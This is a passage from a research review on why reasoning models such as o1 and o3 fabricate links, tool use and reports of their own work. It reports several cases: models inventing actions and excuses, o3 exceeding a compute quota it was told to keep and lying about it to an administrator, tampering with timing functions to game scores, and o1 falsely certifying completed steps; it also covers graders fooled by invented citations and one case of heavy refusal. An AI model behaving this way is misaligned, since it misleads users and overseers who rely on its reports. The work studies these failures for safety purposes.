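- The training data included machine-written answers with invented links.
- At least part of the reward came from a model that judged how good a reply looked and couldn't open links.
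- That grader didn't see the chain of thought, where the plan to invent links was visible.
- No other part of the reward penalised invented links enough to matter.

Under these conditions, a plausible link scores as well as a real one. For the mechanism to work, a reply full of links must also score higher than an admission that the model can't look anything up (the condition $b > h$ from the threshold analysis). That seems likely if the grader judges helpfulness by appearance, but OpenAI hasn't disclosed enough about the training to confirm any of these conditions.

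The hypothesis predicts similar behaviour wherever a reply can look right but be wrong. In mathematics, a model might plan in its chain of thought to include plausible but false steps. In one informal test, o1 was asked to prove both a statement and its opposite, and it supplied a "proof" of each. This only weakly supports the hypothesis, because a model that reasons badly would do the same without planning to deceive.

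A sceptic objected that o1-preview may not have known that the brownie links were false. Language models memorise many web addresses in pretraining, so a model may recall a page's address even if it can't retrieve the page. Sally's Baking Addiction is a real site with many brownie recipes, and GPT-4o treated the link as genuine when the sceptic asked about it. "Plausible" can also mean "reasonable". On this reading, the model was recalling addresses as well as it could without checking them.

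Others replied by pointing to the wording of the chain of thought. The instruction there is to provide "actual or plausible links" and then, because the model can't retrieve actual ones, to format plausible ones. The contrast suggests that "plausible" meant "not actual", though the person who made this argument conceded that it wasn't conclusive. Even if the sceptic is right about what the model knew, its answer was at least a bluff, because it presented unchecked addresses as working references.

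A tester could check whether it was a lie by asking the model about each address separately, where nothing favours a long list, and comparing those answers with the original one. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) makes a similar comparison on other subjects, measuring a model's honesty separately from the accuracy of its beliefs. Larger models had more accurate beliefs but weren't more honest. Most of the leading models it tested did well on existing truthfulness benchmarks, yet showed a substantial tendency to lie under pressure. So models do sometimes contradict their own beliefs, but this doesn't show whether o1-preview did so about brownies.

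### An imaginary laptop

In April 2025, Transluce, a nonprofit lab that builds tools for examining AI systems, published an audit of a pre-release version of o3. The model had no tool for running code in these tests. Transluce collected more than a thousand conversations with it. In some, a person played the user, and in others the user was an investigator agent, a language model instructed to draw out a particular behaviour.

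In 71 cases, o3 claimed to have run code on a laptop of its own. TechSpot describes a case in which o3 said it had run the code on a 2021 MacBook Pro "outside of ChatGPT" and copied the results into its answer.

In another conversation, a user asked o3 for a random prime number. When the user questioned its answer, o3 cited overwhelming statistical evidence that the number was prime. When pressed further, it claimed to have checked the number with SymPy, a Python library for mathematics, and printed the program's supposed output along with performance figures. The number was divisible by 3. o3 then blamed a typing error and claimed that it had generated a real prime but lost it in a clipboard glitch. It said the original was gone because it had already closed the interpreter.

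In the exchange, o3 defended one fabricated action with several more, even after the user had disproved its answer. This doesn't show how often ordinary users encounter such behavior. If a model makes a false claim about its actions in 2% of its replies, independently each time, a tester who questions it for ten turns will get at least one such claim in about 18% of conversations. An investigator agent that adapts its questions will probably elicit false claims more often.

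Transluce scored conversations for severity and counted an attempt as a success only if its score was above a cut-off, so the success rates also depend on the cut-off it chose. It found that o-series models were more likely than OpenAI's GPT models to falsely claim they had used a code tool, but it warned against treating the results as a general comparison.

People who used the released version of o3 reported similar claims. In one example that thezvi collected, o3 claimed to a user looking for oatmeal to have made several phone calls within eight seconds to confirm details about a café. In another, when a user asked for the sources behind a statistic on Fulbright scholarships, o3 cited private chats and in-person question sessions. These anecdotes confirm that the behaviour occurred outside audits, but they can't show how often it happens either, because people share the strangest replies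 they get.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, caught a model misreporting its own actions. According to OpenAI's o3 system card, Apollo gave the model an urgent training task but only 100 compute credits, too few to finish it, and told it not to change the quota. The model raised the quota to 500 and ran the task. When a system administrator asked about the unusual usage, the model replied that it had stayed within the original limit and made up another explanation for its success.

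Apollo's test gives stronger evidence of lying than the laptop claims do, because the model had changed the quota itself during the same task and its false report concealed this. But the test strongly pushed the model to pursue a goal, so it is a poor guide to typical use.

### More answers and more wrong answers

OpenAI's (2025) system card for o3 and the smaller o4-mini, released on 16 April 2025, includes PersonQA, a test of publicly available facts about people. PersonQA shows how often a model answers when it could abstain, but it doesn't measure fabricated actions because its questions concern facts about the outside world.

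The table treats the accuracy and hallucination rates as shares of all questions and counts the remainder as unanswered. OpenAI describes accuracy as the share of attempted answers that are correct, but the two rates would then add up to 100%, and they don't.

| Model | Right | Hallucinated | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% |

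OpenAI explains that o3 makes more claims overall, and therefore more accurate and more inaccurate ones. The figures fit this explanation. On this reading, o3 answered 92% of the questions and o1 answered 63%. Of the 29 percentage points between them, 12 were additional right answers and 17 were additional wrong ones.

Whether that counts as progress depends on how heavily errors are penalized. Under right-or-wrong grading, o3 scores 0.59 and o1 scores 0.47, so a developer who judged them by accuracy alone would prefer o3, which hallucinated twice as often. If each wrong answer loses one point, o1 scores higher, by 0.31 to 0.26. The two models tie at a penalty of about 0.7 points.

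OpenAI says it needs more research to understand why o3 made more claims than o1. Training with binary rewards could have taught o3 to answer whenever it had some chance of being right. But o3 might also have been more confident in its knowledge than o1 and no more willing to guess. PersonQA can't distinguish between these explanations because it records only the answer.

The hallucination rate rose less on SimpleQA, a set of about four thousand short factual questions, from 44% for o1 to 51% for o3. This fits the same pattern, because o1 had already answered about 91% of the questions, so there were few left for o3 to start guessing on.

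More reinforcement learning has not always meant more hallucination. In the December 2024 card, OpenAI reported hallucination rates on PersonQA of 30% for GPT-4o, 23% for o1-preview and 20% for o1. The first reasoning models hallucinated less on this test than GPT-4o, which had no chain of thought, and o3 roughly returned to GPT-4o's level. Comparisons across the cards are approximate, because OpenAI retested o1 in its latest version for the April card and got 16%.

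A model's readiness to say it doesn't know can also change quickly. On ambiguous questions from a bias test where the right answer was "Unknown", GPT-4o chose it 97% of the time, o1-preview 63% and o1 96%. OpenAI had largely reversed the drop seen in o1-preview within three months.

Hallucination rates also vary between developers. In August 2025, OpenAI reported tests without web browsing in which Anthropic's Claude models declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions, while OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini declined less often and hallucinated more. Declining so often made the Claude models less useful, and their accuracy was still low when they did answer.

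In *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card*, the software developer Simon Willison pointed out that PersonQA is an internal test and that OpenAI had apparently shared no further details about it. He doubted that the rise from 16% to 33% deserved so many headlines. Without seeing the questions, outsiders can't tell whether the rise came from obscure people, ambiguous questions or something else.

### Six explanations

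Auditors can vary the prompt, the tools and the conversation history, but not the reward, because training is already over. They can therefore test some explanations of the false claims much better than others.

| Proposed cause | Prediction |
|---|---|
| The grader couldn't check the claims | False claims cluster where the grader lacked evidence, and training with a better-informed grader reduces them |
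| Outcome rewards never penalised imagined tools | The habit grows even if no grader reads the reply, mainly on tasks where imagining a tool helps |
| The system discards earlier chains of thought | False accounts appear mostly when a user asks about an earlier answer, and keeping the chain of thought reduces them |
| The model had tools in training but not in the test | Claims refer to tools from training, and stop when the tester supplies those tools |
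| Sycophancy, a bias towards pleasing the user | Claims follow what the user seems to want, and the model backs down when the user expresses doubt |
| Imitation of human text | Claims are ones a person could truthfully make, and the model also makes them before reinforcement learning |

OpenAI discarded its o-series models' chains of thought between turns, so when a user sent a new message, the model could see its earlier replies but not the reasoning behind them. This could explain made-up answers to questions like "How did you get that number?", which asked about something the model could no longer read. The explanation fits the prime-number exchange, where most of the fabrications answered follow-up questions. It doesn't fit the brownie links, because o1-preview formed the plan and wrote the false references in a single turn. Discarded reasoning also doesn't explain why a model would make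 something up instead of saying that it has no record.

o3's training gives some support to the explanation based on missing tools. OpenAI says that o3 uses tools such as Python and web browsing within its chain of thought, and Transluce tested it without a code tool. A model that has learned to run Python might continue to write as though it could. But Transluce saw false claims about code from o1 and o3-mini as well, which OpenAI had released without a Python tool. The phone calls are also hard to explain in this way, because OpenAI lists no telephone among o3's tools.

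The evidence on sycophancy is mixed. In one case that thezvi quotes, o3 invented details about an Airbnb host and admitted this when the user questioned them. In the prime-number exchange, o3 kept defending its story, whereas a mainly sycophantic model would have conceded early. Sycophancy could still explain why o3 gave an impressive answer in the first place.

o3's claims to have spent a weekend or an afternoon reading a document may come from imitating people. A commenter who had seen such claims argued that they make no sense as lies, because they are too obviously false to fool anyone and gain the model nothing. A user would rather have an answer in 36 seconds than wait for a weekend. But a person who had done the same task could truthfully say these things, and a model trained on human text may be filling in the details of a human character. The clipboard glitch and the closed interpreter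 fit this account, because they are ordinary excuses for someone who works at a computer.

Training can reinforce these claims if the grader rewards them, even though, as this argument shows, they gain nothing from the user. A grader with a rubric might well have given a higher score to a reply that mentioned a weekend of careful reading, particularly if the rubric rewarded visible effort. Another participant in the discussion argued that o3's behaviour was what one would expect from a model that had learned to exploit such graders. thezvi quotes the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who similarly attributed o3's odd hallucinations to "softer verification functions", meaning graders less strict than an exact check of the answer.

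METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI capabilities, found that o3 attempted reward hacking, or exploiting how it was scored, in roughly 1% of its task attempts, according to OpenAI. When asked to speed up an operation on a graphics processor, o3 successfully tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs. Its methods included replacing the timing functions so that they recorded a tiny running time. These results make it more plausible that o3's training rewarded exploiting graders, but they don't show that any grader rewarded a claim about a laptop.

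Imitation alone also does not easily explain Transluce's finding that o-series models made more false claims about code than GPT models, since both had learned from human text. The defender of the imitation explanation suggested that heavy reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers had weakened the earlier training that taught the model to behave as an AI assistant. On this account, the content of the false claims comes from imitating human text, and the claims became more common because of reinforcement learning.

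Outcome rewards could have reinforced o3's habit of imagining tools more directly if the habit helped it reach right answers, as in the worked example with GRPO. An audit could look for this by comparing o3's accuracy when it does and doesn't imagine a tool. Even a clear difference wouldn't show that training had reinforced the habit for that reason, because harder problems might lead o3 both to imagine tools more often and to make more mistakes.

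Several of these causes probably operated together. For instance, a model whose chain of thought had been discarded could have nothing true to report, and could then give an excuse it had learned from human text.

### One impossible task, two models

Halstead and Westover came closer to testing the effect of training by giving the same prompts to two related models. They began by asking o3-mini to execute code by hand. One prompt contained a program that searches for the prime factors of 6,340,427 and asked the model to say whether it had skipped any steps. The number is $1861 \times 3407$, so an honest execution needs about 1,860 trial divisions before it finds a factor. o3-mini almost always concluded that the number was prime, and often told the user that it had skipped nothing. In the most blatant example, the summary of its chain of thought records both that it had skipped steps and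 that it would tell the user the opposite.

They trace this to deliberative alignment, a method OpenAI used for its o-series models. The model first learns from examples of reasoning about OpenAI's written rules for its behaviour. In a later reinforcement learning stage, a reward model scores how well its replies follow those rules, without seeing the chain of thought. A model that has taken a shortcut can start again, admit the shortcut, or claim to have followed the procedure. If its answer looks right, the false claim should score best. If the answer is wrong, admitting uncertainty may reduce the penalty, so lying raises the score mainly when the model is confident in its answer.

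One observation supports the part about confidence. The program contained a comment implying that the number was prime. When Halstead and Westover deleted the comment, o3-mini still called the number prime but was much less likely to lie that it had done an exhaustive search.

They also consider whether the model is misapplying its honesty rule. OpenAI's rules allow some later instructions to override earlier ones, and the model might take a request as absurd as checking some 2,500 possible factors by hand as an invitation to pretend. More capable models should make this mistake less often, whereas if the reward is responsible, models trained more with it should lie more.

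To compare these predictions, they ran five versions of the prompt about 30 times each on o1-preview and o1. They understood that OpenAI had trained o1-preview without the reinforcement learning stage of deliberative alignment. The "strong hint" in the table is a comment giving the number itself as the expected output. The remaining runs were unclear or failed.

| Prompt | o1-preview: admitted / lied | o1: admitted / lied |
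|---|---|---|
| Strong hint | 19 / 3 | 0 / 9 |
| Strong hint, reworded question | 19 / 9 | 0 / 30 |
| Mild hint | 11 / 12 | 1 / 26 |
| No hint | 3 / 15 | 0 / 30 |
| No hint, reply in two parts | 8 / 22 | 2 / 28 |

In total, o1-preview admitted the shortcut 60 times and lied 61 times, while o1 admitted it 3 times and lied 123 times. This increase in lying matches the reward explanation and goes against the idea that a better model would apply the honesty rule correctly. But Halstead and Westover acknowledge that o1 may have had other training, so the extra lies can't be attributed to one stage of training. "Lied" here means that the reply made a false claim about following the instructions, which is weaker evidence of intent than o3-mini's chain of thought.

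The counts also complicate the explanation based on confidence. The prompts with a mild hint and with no hint end in the same question. Without the hint, o1-preview admitted the shortcut 3 times instead of 11, and both models lied slightly more. The opposite happened with o3-mini. With about 30 runs per prompt, chance may account for part of the difference, but a hint evidently doesn't affect all models the same way.

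OpenAI's monitor also ranked the two models in the opposite order. It counted 389 intentional hallucinations for o1-preview and 43 for o1, while o1 lied about twice as often as o1-preview on the factoring prompts. Both results can be correct. OpenAI's prompts imitated ordinary conversations, and most of the intentional hallucinations involved references. Halstead and Westover instead chose a task that the models couldn't complete and asked them to certify that they had done it. OpenAI may have trained o1 to stop inventing references without affecting its claims about its own work. The monitor may also have had less evidence of intent in o1's chains of thought.

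## Training experiments: does rewarding only the answer increase false claims?

Researchers can train a smaller open model with a reward they wrote and count its false claims before and after training. Auditors don't have that control over OpenAI's o3. The best-controlled experiments compare a model with an earlier version of itself or with a copy trained slightly differently. Others compare already released models, where differences other than the reward are more likely to affect the results.

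### Answers to unanswerable problems

If abstaining always earns zero, training should make models abstain less. Shi, Zhao and Song tested this in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025) on three Qwen2.5 models and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, all with 8 billion parameters or fewer. They trained each model on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for the right answer and 0 for anything else. Every prompt told the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer.

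They then gave the models three sets of unanswerable questions: word problems, factual questions (such as where all aliens are located) and competition problems with something essential missing or contradictory. After training, every model refused less often on all three sets. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% of the word problems before training and 8% afterwards. In one example, a problem about consecutive integers no longer contains enough information to solve it, but a model with the standard training assumes there are 18 integers and answers 37.

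Before training, a model that refused 30% of unanswerable problems was already answering the other 70%, so training weakened a tendency that was already weak. The measure also counts only the exact phrase "I don't know" in the answer box as a refusal, so a model that writes "cannot be determined" there is counted as hallucinating.

Shi and colleagues next replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions and gave a reward of 1 for refusing to answer them. The table compares standard training with the 10% mix.

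| Model | Refusals, word problems | Refusals, factual questions | Accuracy, AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 55% → 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 57% → 50% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 57% → 47% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 15% → 12% |

This is good causal evidence, because the two runs differ only in a tenth of the problems and what the model earns for refusing them. The cost in accuracy was mostly smaller on the other four mathematics tests, at 5 points or less. (AMC 2023 is a school competition with only 40 problems, though the figures average eight runs.)

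The reward can explain both the recovery and its cost. Let $u$ be the probability that a problem is unanswerable, as far as the policy can tell, and let $p$ be its chance of solving the problem if an answer exists. Refusing earns $u$ on average and answering earns $(1-u)p$, so refusing pays when

$$p < \frac{u}{1-u}.$$

In standard training $u = 0$, and refusing never raises the expected reward. A policy that can't distinguish answerable from unanswerable problems has to set $u$ to the share of unanswerable ones. At a share of 10%, it should refuse any problem that it would solve less than 11% of the time. At 30% the cut-off rises to 43%, and at 50% it should refuse everything. A policy that recognises missing information can do much better, but it has the same incentive to refuse when it is unsure whether a problem is answerable. At the highest share, 50%, accuracy on solvable problems fell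 from about 55% to 45% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 36% to 25% for the Llama model.

Shi and colleagues interpret the refusals on factual questions as evidence that the models learned to recognise the limits of their knowledge. A simpler possibility is that the models started refusing factual questions in general, which would have produced the same 99%. The tests can't rule this out because all five sets of answerable questions were mathematical.

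### Inventing a tool

o3 also claimed to have run code that it never ran. Yin, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *The Reasoning Trap*, measured something close to this with SimpleToolHalluBench, a test they built from 296 software tools. In one condition, the user asks the model to use a named tool, such as one that looks up restaurant addresses, and the model has no tools at all. In the other, the user describes a task and the model has a single irrelevant tool, like a calculator for a question about the weather. In both conditions the model should say that it lacks the right tool. Another model, DeepSeek-R1, judged the replies.

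Yin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on SynTool, a collection of synthetic tasks that each come with the tools needed to solve them. The reward depended on the outcome of the task. They also trained a copy to call tools without thinking first, and tried two remedies on the model that had learned to think first.

| Version of the model | Hallucinates, no tool | Hallucinates, irrelevant tool | Reward on SynTool |
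|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Trained without thinking | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| Trained to think first | 90.2% | 100% | 0.45 |
| … with a warning in the prompt | 87.5% | 98.9% | 0.44 |
| … with preference training | 55.8% | 71.4% | 0.34 |

Worse instruction following alone doesn't explain the change, since the model's scores on two tests of that ability fell by less than 3 points. Its score on a separate test of tool use rose from 13.6 to 23.5. But the right tools were always available in training, so the model could never earn a reward by saying "I don't have that tool."

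To test whether the increase in hallucination required training on tools, Yin and colleagues trained the same starting model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that involve no tools. Both hallucination rates rose again as the model's accuracy improved.

The effect that Shi and colleagues found may explain part of that rise. The judge is instructed to count any direct answer as a hallucination, because nobody could answer these questions correctly without the tool. Every GSM8K problem has an answer, so the training may have made the model more likely to answer any question. It would then do worse on the benchmark even if it never mentioned a tool.

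Some replies, however, clearly fabricate an action. A user asked for the address of the Blue Elephant Restaurant, and the model trained on mathematics claimed to have found it with the tool, at an address in "Anytown, USA". But Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had made the same claim before this training, with an address in "Foodville, USA". In another example, a user asked the SynTool-trained model to transfer $500 between two accounts. It wrote out a function call and said the call would transfer the money. The benchmark counts this as a hallucination too, although the model didn't report a result. The hallucination rates therefore combine false reports, attempts to use missing tools and plain guesses.

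### Whether thinking is to blame

The two SynTool runs used the same data, reward and settings and differed only in the thinking step, so Yin and colleagues associate the increase in hallucination mainly with reasoning rather than with reinforcement learning in general. The comparison is suggestive but not quite fair, because the model that thought first also gained far more reward during training (0.23 against 0.06). If hallucination grows with how strongly training has reinforced tool use, that difference alone would make the thinking model hallucinate more. Comparing an early checkpoint of the thinking model with the other model at the same reward would better separate the two explanations.

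Qwen3 models allow another test because users can switch their thinking on and off without changing the weights. With thinking on, the rate at which the 8-billion-parameter model misused an irrelevant tool rose from 36.2% to 56.8%. When it had no tool, the rate at which it invented one rose from 4.1% to 5.4%, a difference of about four replies out of 296. Thinking seems to increase this model's misuse of irrelevant tools, but the evidence that it makes the model invent tools is weak. Even the larger effect could come from habits that Qwen's developers trained into the thinking mode.

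Yin and colleagues conclude from the remedies they tested that reducing hallucination unavoidably makes a model less useful. Warning the model not to use missing tools had almost no effect. They also tried Direct Preference Optimization, which trains a model on pairs of replies to make the better one more likely relative to the worse one. The better reply admitted that the tool was missing, or used the tool properly when it was available. This training removed about 62% of the increase in hallucination in the no-tool condition, but also 48% of the gain in reward.

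"Unavoidably" is too strong, because the evidence comes from two remedies applied to one model after training had already caused the problem. Shi and colleagues included unanswerable cases in the reinforcement learning itself and lost much less, though on different tasks.

The researchers also searched the model's activations for differences between correct and hallucinated replies. In the later layers, a simple classifier could tell them apart with roughly 64% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. That accuracy is too low to establish whether the model represents its claims about tools as false.

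### Factual errors in reasoning models

In *The Hallucination Dilemma*, Li and Ng (2025) compared six pairs of released models, each with an ordinary model and a counterpart trained for reasoning. Some of the reasoning models had gone through large-scale reinforcement learning, while others had only learned to imitate the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a method called distillation. The reasoning models did much worse on three tests of factual accuracy. The table lists two of the pairs and two OpenAI models that Li and Ng tested outside the six pairs.

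| Ordinary → reasoning model | TruthfulQA | HaluEval-QA | HalluQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 53.0 → 45.2 | 70.6 → 51.8 | 59.1 → 51.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct → R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 36.7 → 6.9 | 38.4 → 11.6 | 32.0 → 3.1 |
| GPT-4o → o1 | 59.0 → 62.4 | 62.6 → 70.2 | 53.1 → 56.0 |

Higher scores are better, so o1 was more accurate than GPT-4o on all three tests. Reasoning training evidently doesn't always make a model less factual. Developers also change many things between releases, so we can't attribute even the declines to outcome rewards.

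Some of the scores raise doubts about the measure. In HaluEval-QA, the model picks the correct answer from two candidates, so random guessing should score about 50%. Being misinformed doesn't fully explain a score of 11.6%. The model may be failing to give usable answers, for instance because its reasoning runs past the length limit. Li and Ng examined 200 questions that DeepSeek-V3 got right and DeepSeek-R1 got wrong, and traced most of the errors to faulty reasoning steps. Their smallest error category includes incomplete outputs, but they didn't do the same check for the small distilled models.

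They propose three reasons why outcome rewards would cause hallucination:

- When right answers are rare, the training signal is mostly zero with occasional large jumps. If the policy is right with probability $p$, the signal's standard deviation is about $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ times its average, or roughly 10 times at $p = 0.01$.
- To find rare right answers, the policy has to keep trying varied outputs, and this randomness produces more false statements.
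- A policy that always gives the same wrong answer never sees a reward, so nothing pushes it towards a better one.

These arguments explain why training might fail to correct an error, but not why a trained model would make more false claims than before. They also apply mainly to training that goes badly, whereas in the experiments by Yin and colleagues, hallucination increased while the reward rose.

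Li and Ng's remedy is more convincing than their diagnosis. They split each chain of thought into sentences and had a small checking model compare every sentence with passages from Wikipedia. A sentence scores 1 if the passages support it, $-1$ if they contradict it and 0 if they do neither. The average of these scores is added to the reward for the final answer. The method then corrects the advantage for individual sentences. If an attempt has an advantage of $+1.29$, GRPO would normally apply that to every token, but here the tokens of a contradicted sentence get $-1.29$. In an attempt with a negative advantage, the tokens of a supported sentence get a positive one.

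Li and Ng trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 questions with Wikipedia passages and about 8,000 mathematics problems. Its score rose from 38.2 to 58.4 on TruthfulQA and from 48.0 to 83.0 on HaluEval-QA, and it also improved at mathematics. Ordinary GRPO, which rewarded only the answer, used the same data but did worse than their method on both HaluEval-QA and a mathematics test. Using more than about 2,000 factual questions brought no further gains on HaluEval-QA.

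This approach requires a source that contradicts the false sentence. No Wikipedia passage supports or contradicts "I checked this in Python", so the sentence scores 0 and keeps the advantage given to the whole attempt. A checker would need the trajectory log to assess claims like that one.

### Reasoning that the answer doesn't depend on

A chain of thought can also misrepresent how a model reached its answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, studied this in small Qwen2.5 and Llama models, which they trained with GRPO on 40 kinds of puzzle. They used two measures. The first, causal importance, cuts the chain of thought off after $k$ tokens and asks how likely the model now is to give its eventual answer. Call this probability $p_k$, and let $p_T$ be the probability after the full chain of $T$ tokens. Then

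$$\mathrm{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \mathrm{JS}(p_k, p_T),$$

where JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is zero when the two probabilities are equal. A score near zero means that the model had effectively settled on its answer before it wrote any reasoning. The second measure, sufficiency, removes the answer from the chain of thought and checks whether another model reaches the same answer from the reasoning alone as it does when it also sees the question.

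In Qwen2.5-3B, causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency on 17. In a more extreme case, the 3-billion-parameter Llama model reduced its entire chain of thought on futoshiki, a number puzzle, to "reasoning process here", the placeholder text from its prompt.

Yu and colleagues suspected that the models could solve many of these puzzles without reasoning, so they trained copies to answer directly. On tasks where both measures ended up low, direct answers were about as accurate as answers with reasoning. On the other tasks, reasoning improved accuracy by 18 percentage points. This fits the earlier analysis of GRPO, in which an outcome reward selects among texts that change the answer and lets other text drift.

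The same reward can improve reasoning on tasks where reasoning helps a lot. Training on the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems, raised accuracy from 11% to 56%, causal importance from 0.23 to 0.51 and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42. Sufficiency also generally rose in the 7-billion-parameter model.

Two remedies worked. The first was to fine-tune the model on a few dozen examples of clear reasoning before reinforcement learning. On eight of the worst tasks, sufficiency fell below 0.1 without such examples and reached about 0.65 with 64 of them. The second was to add either measure to the reward, which raised both measures and left accuracy about the same. A policy could inflate its sufficiency score by repeating the question in its reasoning, but sufficiency still improved when paraphrases of the question were removed before scoring.

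None of this measures false statements about the world or about tools, but it is relevant to the audits, which often relied on the chain of thought to judge whether a model was lying. If the answer didn't depend on the reasoning, the reasoning is poor evidence of what the model did.

### A grader that never saw the story

An older experiment studied persuasion in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which usually means training against a reward model. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long stories by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice, and a reward model scored the results. They trained another model to write programs and based its reward only on the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

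People who took no part in the training then judged the outputs, with three minutes for each story question and ten for each program. They approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the outputs after the models were trained, although the models were hardly more accurate. On story questions, training with a reward model made for the task raised the share of wrong answers that people accepted from 41.0% to 65.1%. The share of wrong programs they accepted rose by 18.3 points. One way the model won approval on the story questions was by making up supporting evidence.

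Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later questioned this result in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. They inspected the code and found that the model received only a short opening section of each story. By GPT-4o's assessment, 86–88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer. The reward model received the question, both answers and the argument, but none of the story. According to Chandna and colleagues, the original researchers said that they had limited the information by design, but the original paper doesn't mention this.

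The critics then repeated one of the two story experiments using a newer model, written-out reasoning, and complete stories for both the policy and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they returned to the shortened stories but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. They didn't repeat the human study, so they can't say whether people would still have been misled.

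The original experiment is now weak evidence about ordinary RLHF. It is more useful as an accidental example of a grader that lacks the evidence to check a claim. A reward model that hasn't seen the story can't tell whether a quotation comes from it, so an invented quotation can earn as much reward as a real one. However, the corrected experiment doesn't show how much a better-informed grader helps, because the policy was also given the full story for the first time.

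Unfounded answers can increase even when a persuasive argument can't raise the reward. In later experiments on mathematics, both Shi and colleagues and Yin and colleagues saw this increase under rewards that check the answer by rule.

### Which explanations the experiments favour

These experiments best support a simple version of the reward explanation. If every training task has an answer and abstaining earns nothing, the policy learns to answer, and it keeps answering when it lacks the information or the tool. The 10% mix is the best evidence, because a small change in what earned reward reversed the effect in three of the four models.

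The results also give some support to the idea that o3 made false claims because it lacked the tools it had in training. Training on SynTool, where tools were always available, produced a model that nearly always hallucinated without them. But hallucination also increased after training on GSM8K, so missing tools can't be the only cause. Hallucination doesn't require discarded chains of thought either, since these tests use single requests with no earlier reasoning to discard.

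The tendency to make false claims probably starts with imitation of human text or other earlier training, since Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hallucinated on 34.8% of the no-tool requests before Yin and colleagues trained it. Sycophancy remains hard to rule out, because the no-tool requests ask for a tool by name, and a model that tends to comply might pretend to use it.

Outcome rewards may reinforce imagined tools because these tools help a model reach right answers, but this hypothesis is still untested. Yin and colleagues don't report whether GSM8K attempts with an imagined tool were more accurate during training than attempts without one.

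### How far small models stand for frontier ones

Shi, Yin, Li, Yu and their colleagues all trained models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, mostly Qwen2.5 models, on a narrow range of tasks. Frontier developers train far larger models on many kinds of task, using several graders, some of which may reward admitting failure. The small experiments are therefore better evidence that a reward can cause false claims than of how often frontier models make them.

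In Yin and colleagues' comparisons of larger released models, the reasoning versions also hallucinated more, but the rates were much lower. In the no-tool condition, the reasoning version of Kimi K2, an open model with about a trillion parameters, hallucinated on 4.4% of requests, compared with 1.0% for the ordinary version. For DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter models, the rates were 17.6% and 10.8%. With an irrelevant tool, the reasoning version of Kimi K2 still failed 21.3% of the time.

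Differences in how developers trained these models seem to affect hallucination rates at least as much as model size does. Qwen3-4B hallucinated on 3.4% of no-tool requests in its ordinary version and 29.4% in its reasoning version, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a larger but older model, started at 34.8%. o1 also did better than GPT-4o on the tests by Li and Ng, which is consistent with this.

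## Tests of graders: which false claims reward models and judges miss

Outsiders can't retrain o3 with a different reward, but they can test a publicly available grader on its own. They give the grader outputs whose truth is known and count the false ones it passes or prefers. These tests involve no training, so they show which false outputs a grader would reward, but not whether a model trained against it would learn to produce them.

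### Flagging a claim without detecting it

The cleanest tests use matched outputs. The tester takes a true output, makes one claim in it false and leaves the rest alone. If the grader compares the two versions side by side, guessing gives 50% accuracy. If it scores each version separately, the useful number is

$$\Delta = q - f,$$

where $q$ and $f$ are the detection and false-alarm rates from the threshold analysis, here the shares of false and true versions that the grader flags.

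Reporting $q$ alone can make a judge appear to detect faults that it cannot see. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, built a simulated customer-support desk where a script handles each request correctly and a program then introduces one fault. In 200 of the 300 faulty runs, the fault leaves the final reply unchanged. For example, the agent pays a refund without checking that the customer is eligible. The open model Qwen2.5-14B, judging from only the request and the reply, flagged between 34% and 76% of these runs, depending on the type of fault. It flagged the matching correct runs equally often because its input was the same, so $\Delta$ was zero. When Mohammadi repeated the test with newer software for running the model, the rates fell to between 20% and 26%, and $\Delta$ was still zero.

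### Citations, confidence and detail

In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked three judges to choose between a right and a wrong answer. In one set of 500 pairs, a language model had added invented citations, institutions and scholarly jargon to the wrong answers and left the right ones plain. In another, the wrong answers sounded certain and the right ones hesitant. In a third, the wrong answers had equations and step headings. The table shows how often each judge chose the right answer.

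| Judge | Invented citations | Confident tone | Neat formatting | Invented citations, after a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79% | 99% | 98% | 91% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 71% | 92% | 95% | 83% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 51% | 93% | 91% | 75% |

Invented citations reduced the judges' accuracy by far the most. Answer length also affected the weakest judge, Gemma 4. On school mathematics problems that tested whether judges favour longer answers, it chose correctly 76% of the time, compared with 94% for Claude Opus 4.6.

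The results don't include pairs in which both answers are plain, so some of these errors may have nothing to do with citations. But the citation and confidence sets can be roughly compared because both draw on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Gemma 4 was right 93% of the time when the wrong answer only sounded confident, so it could probably identify most of the correct answers but picked the cited falsehoods anyway.

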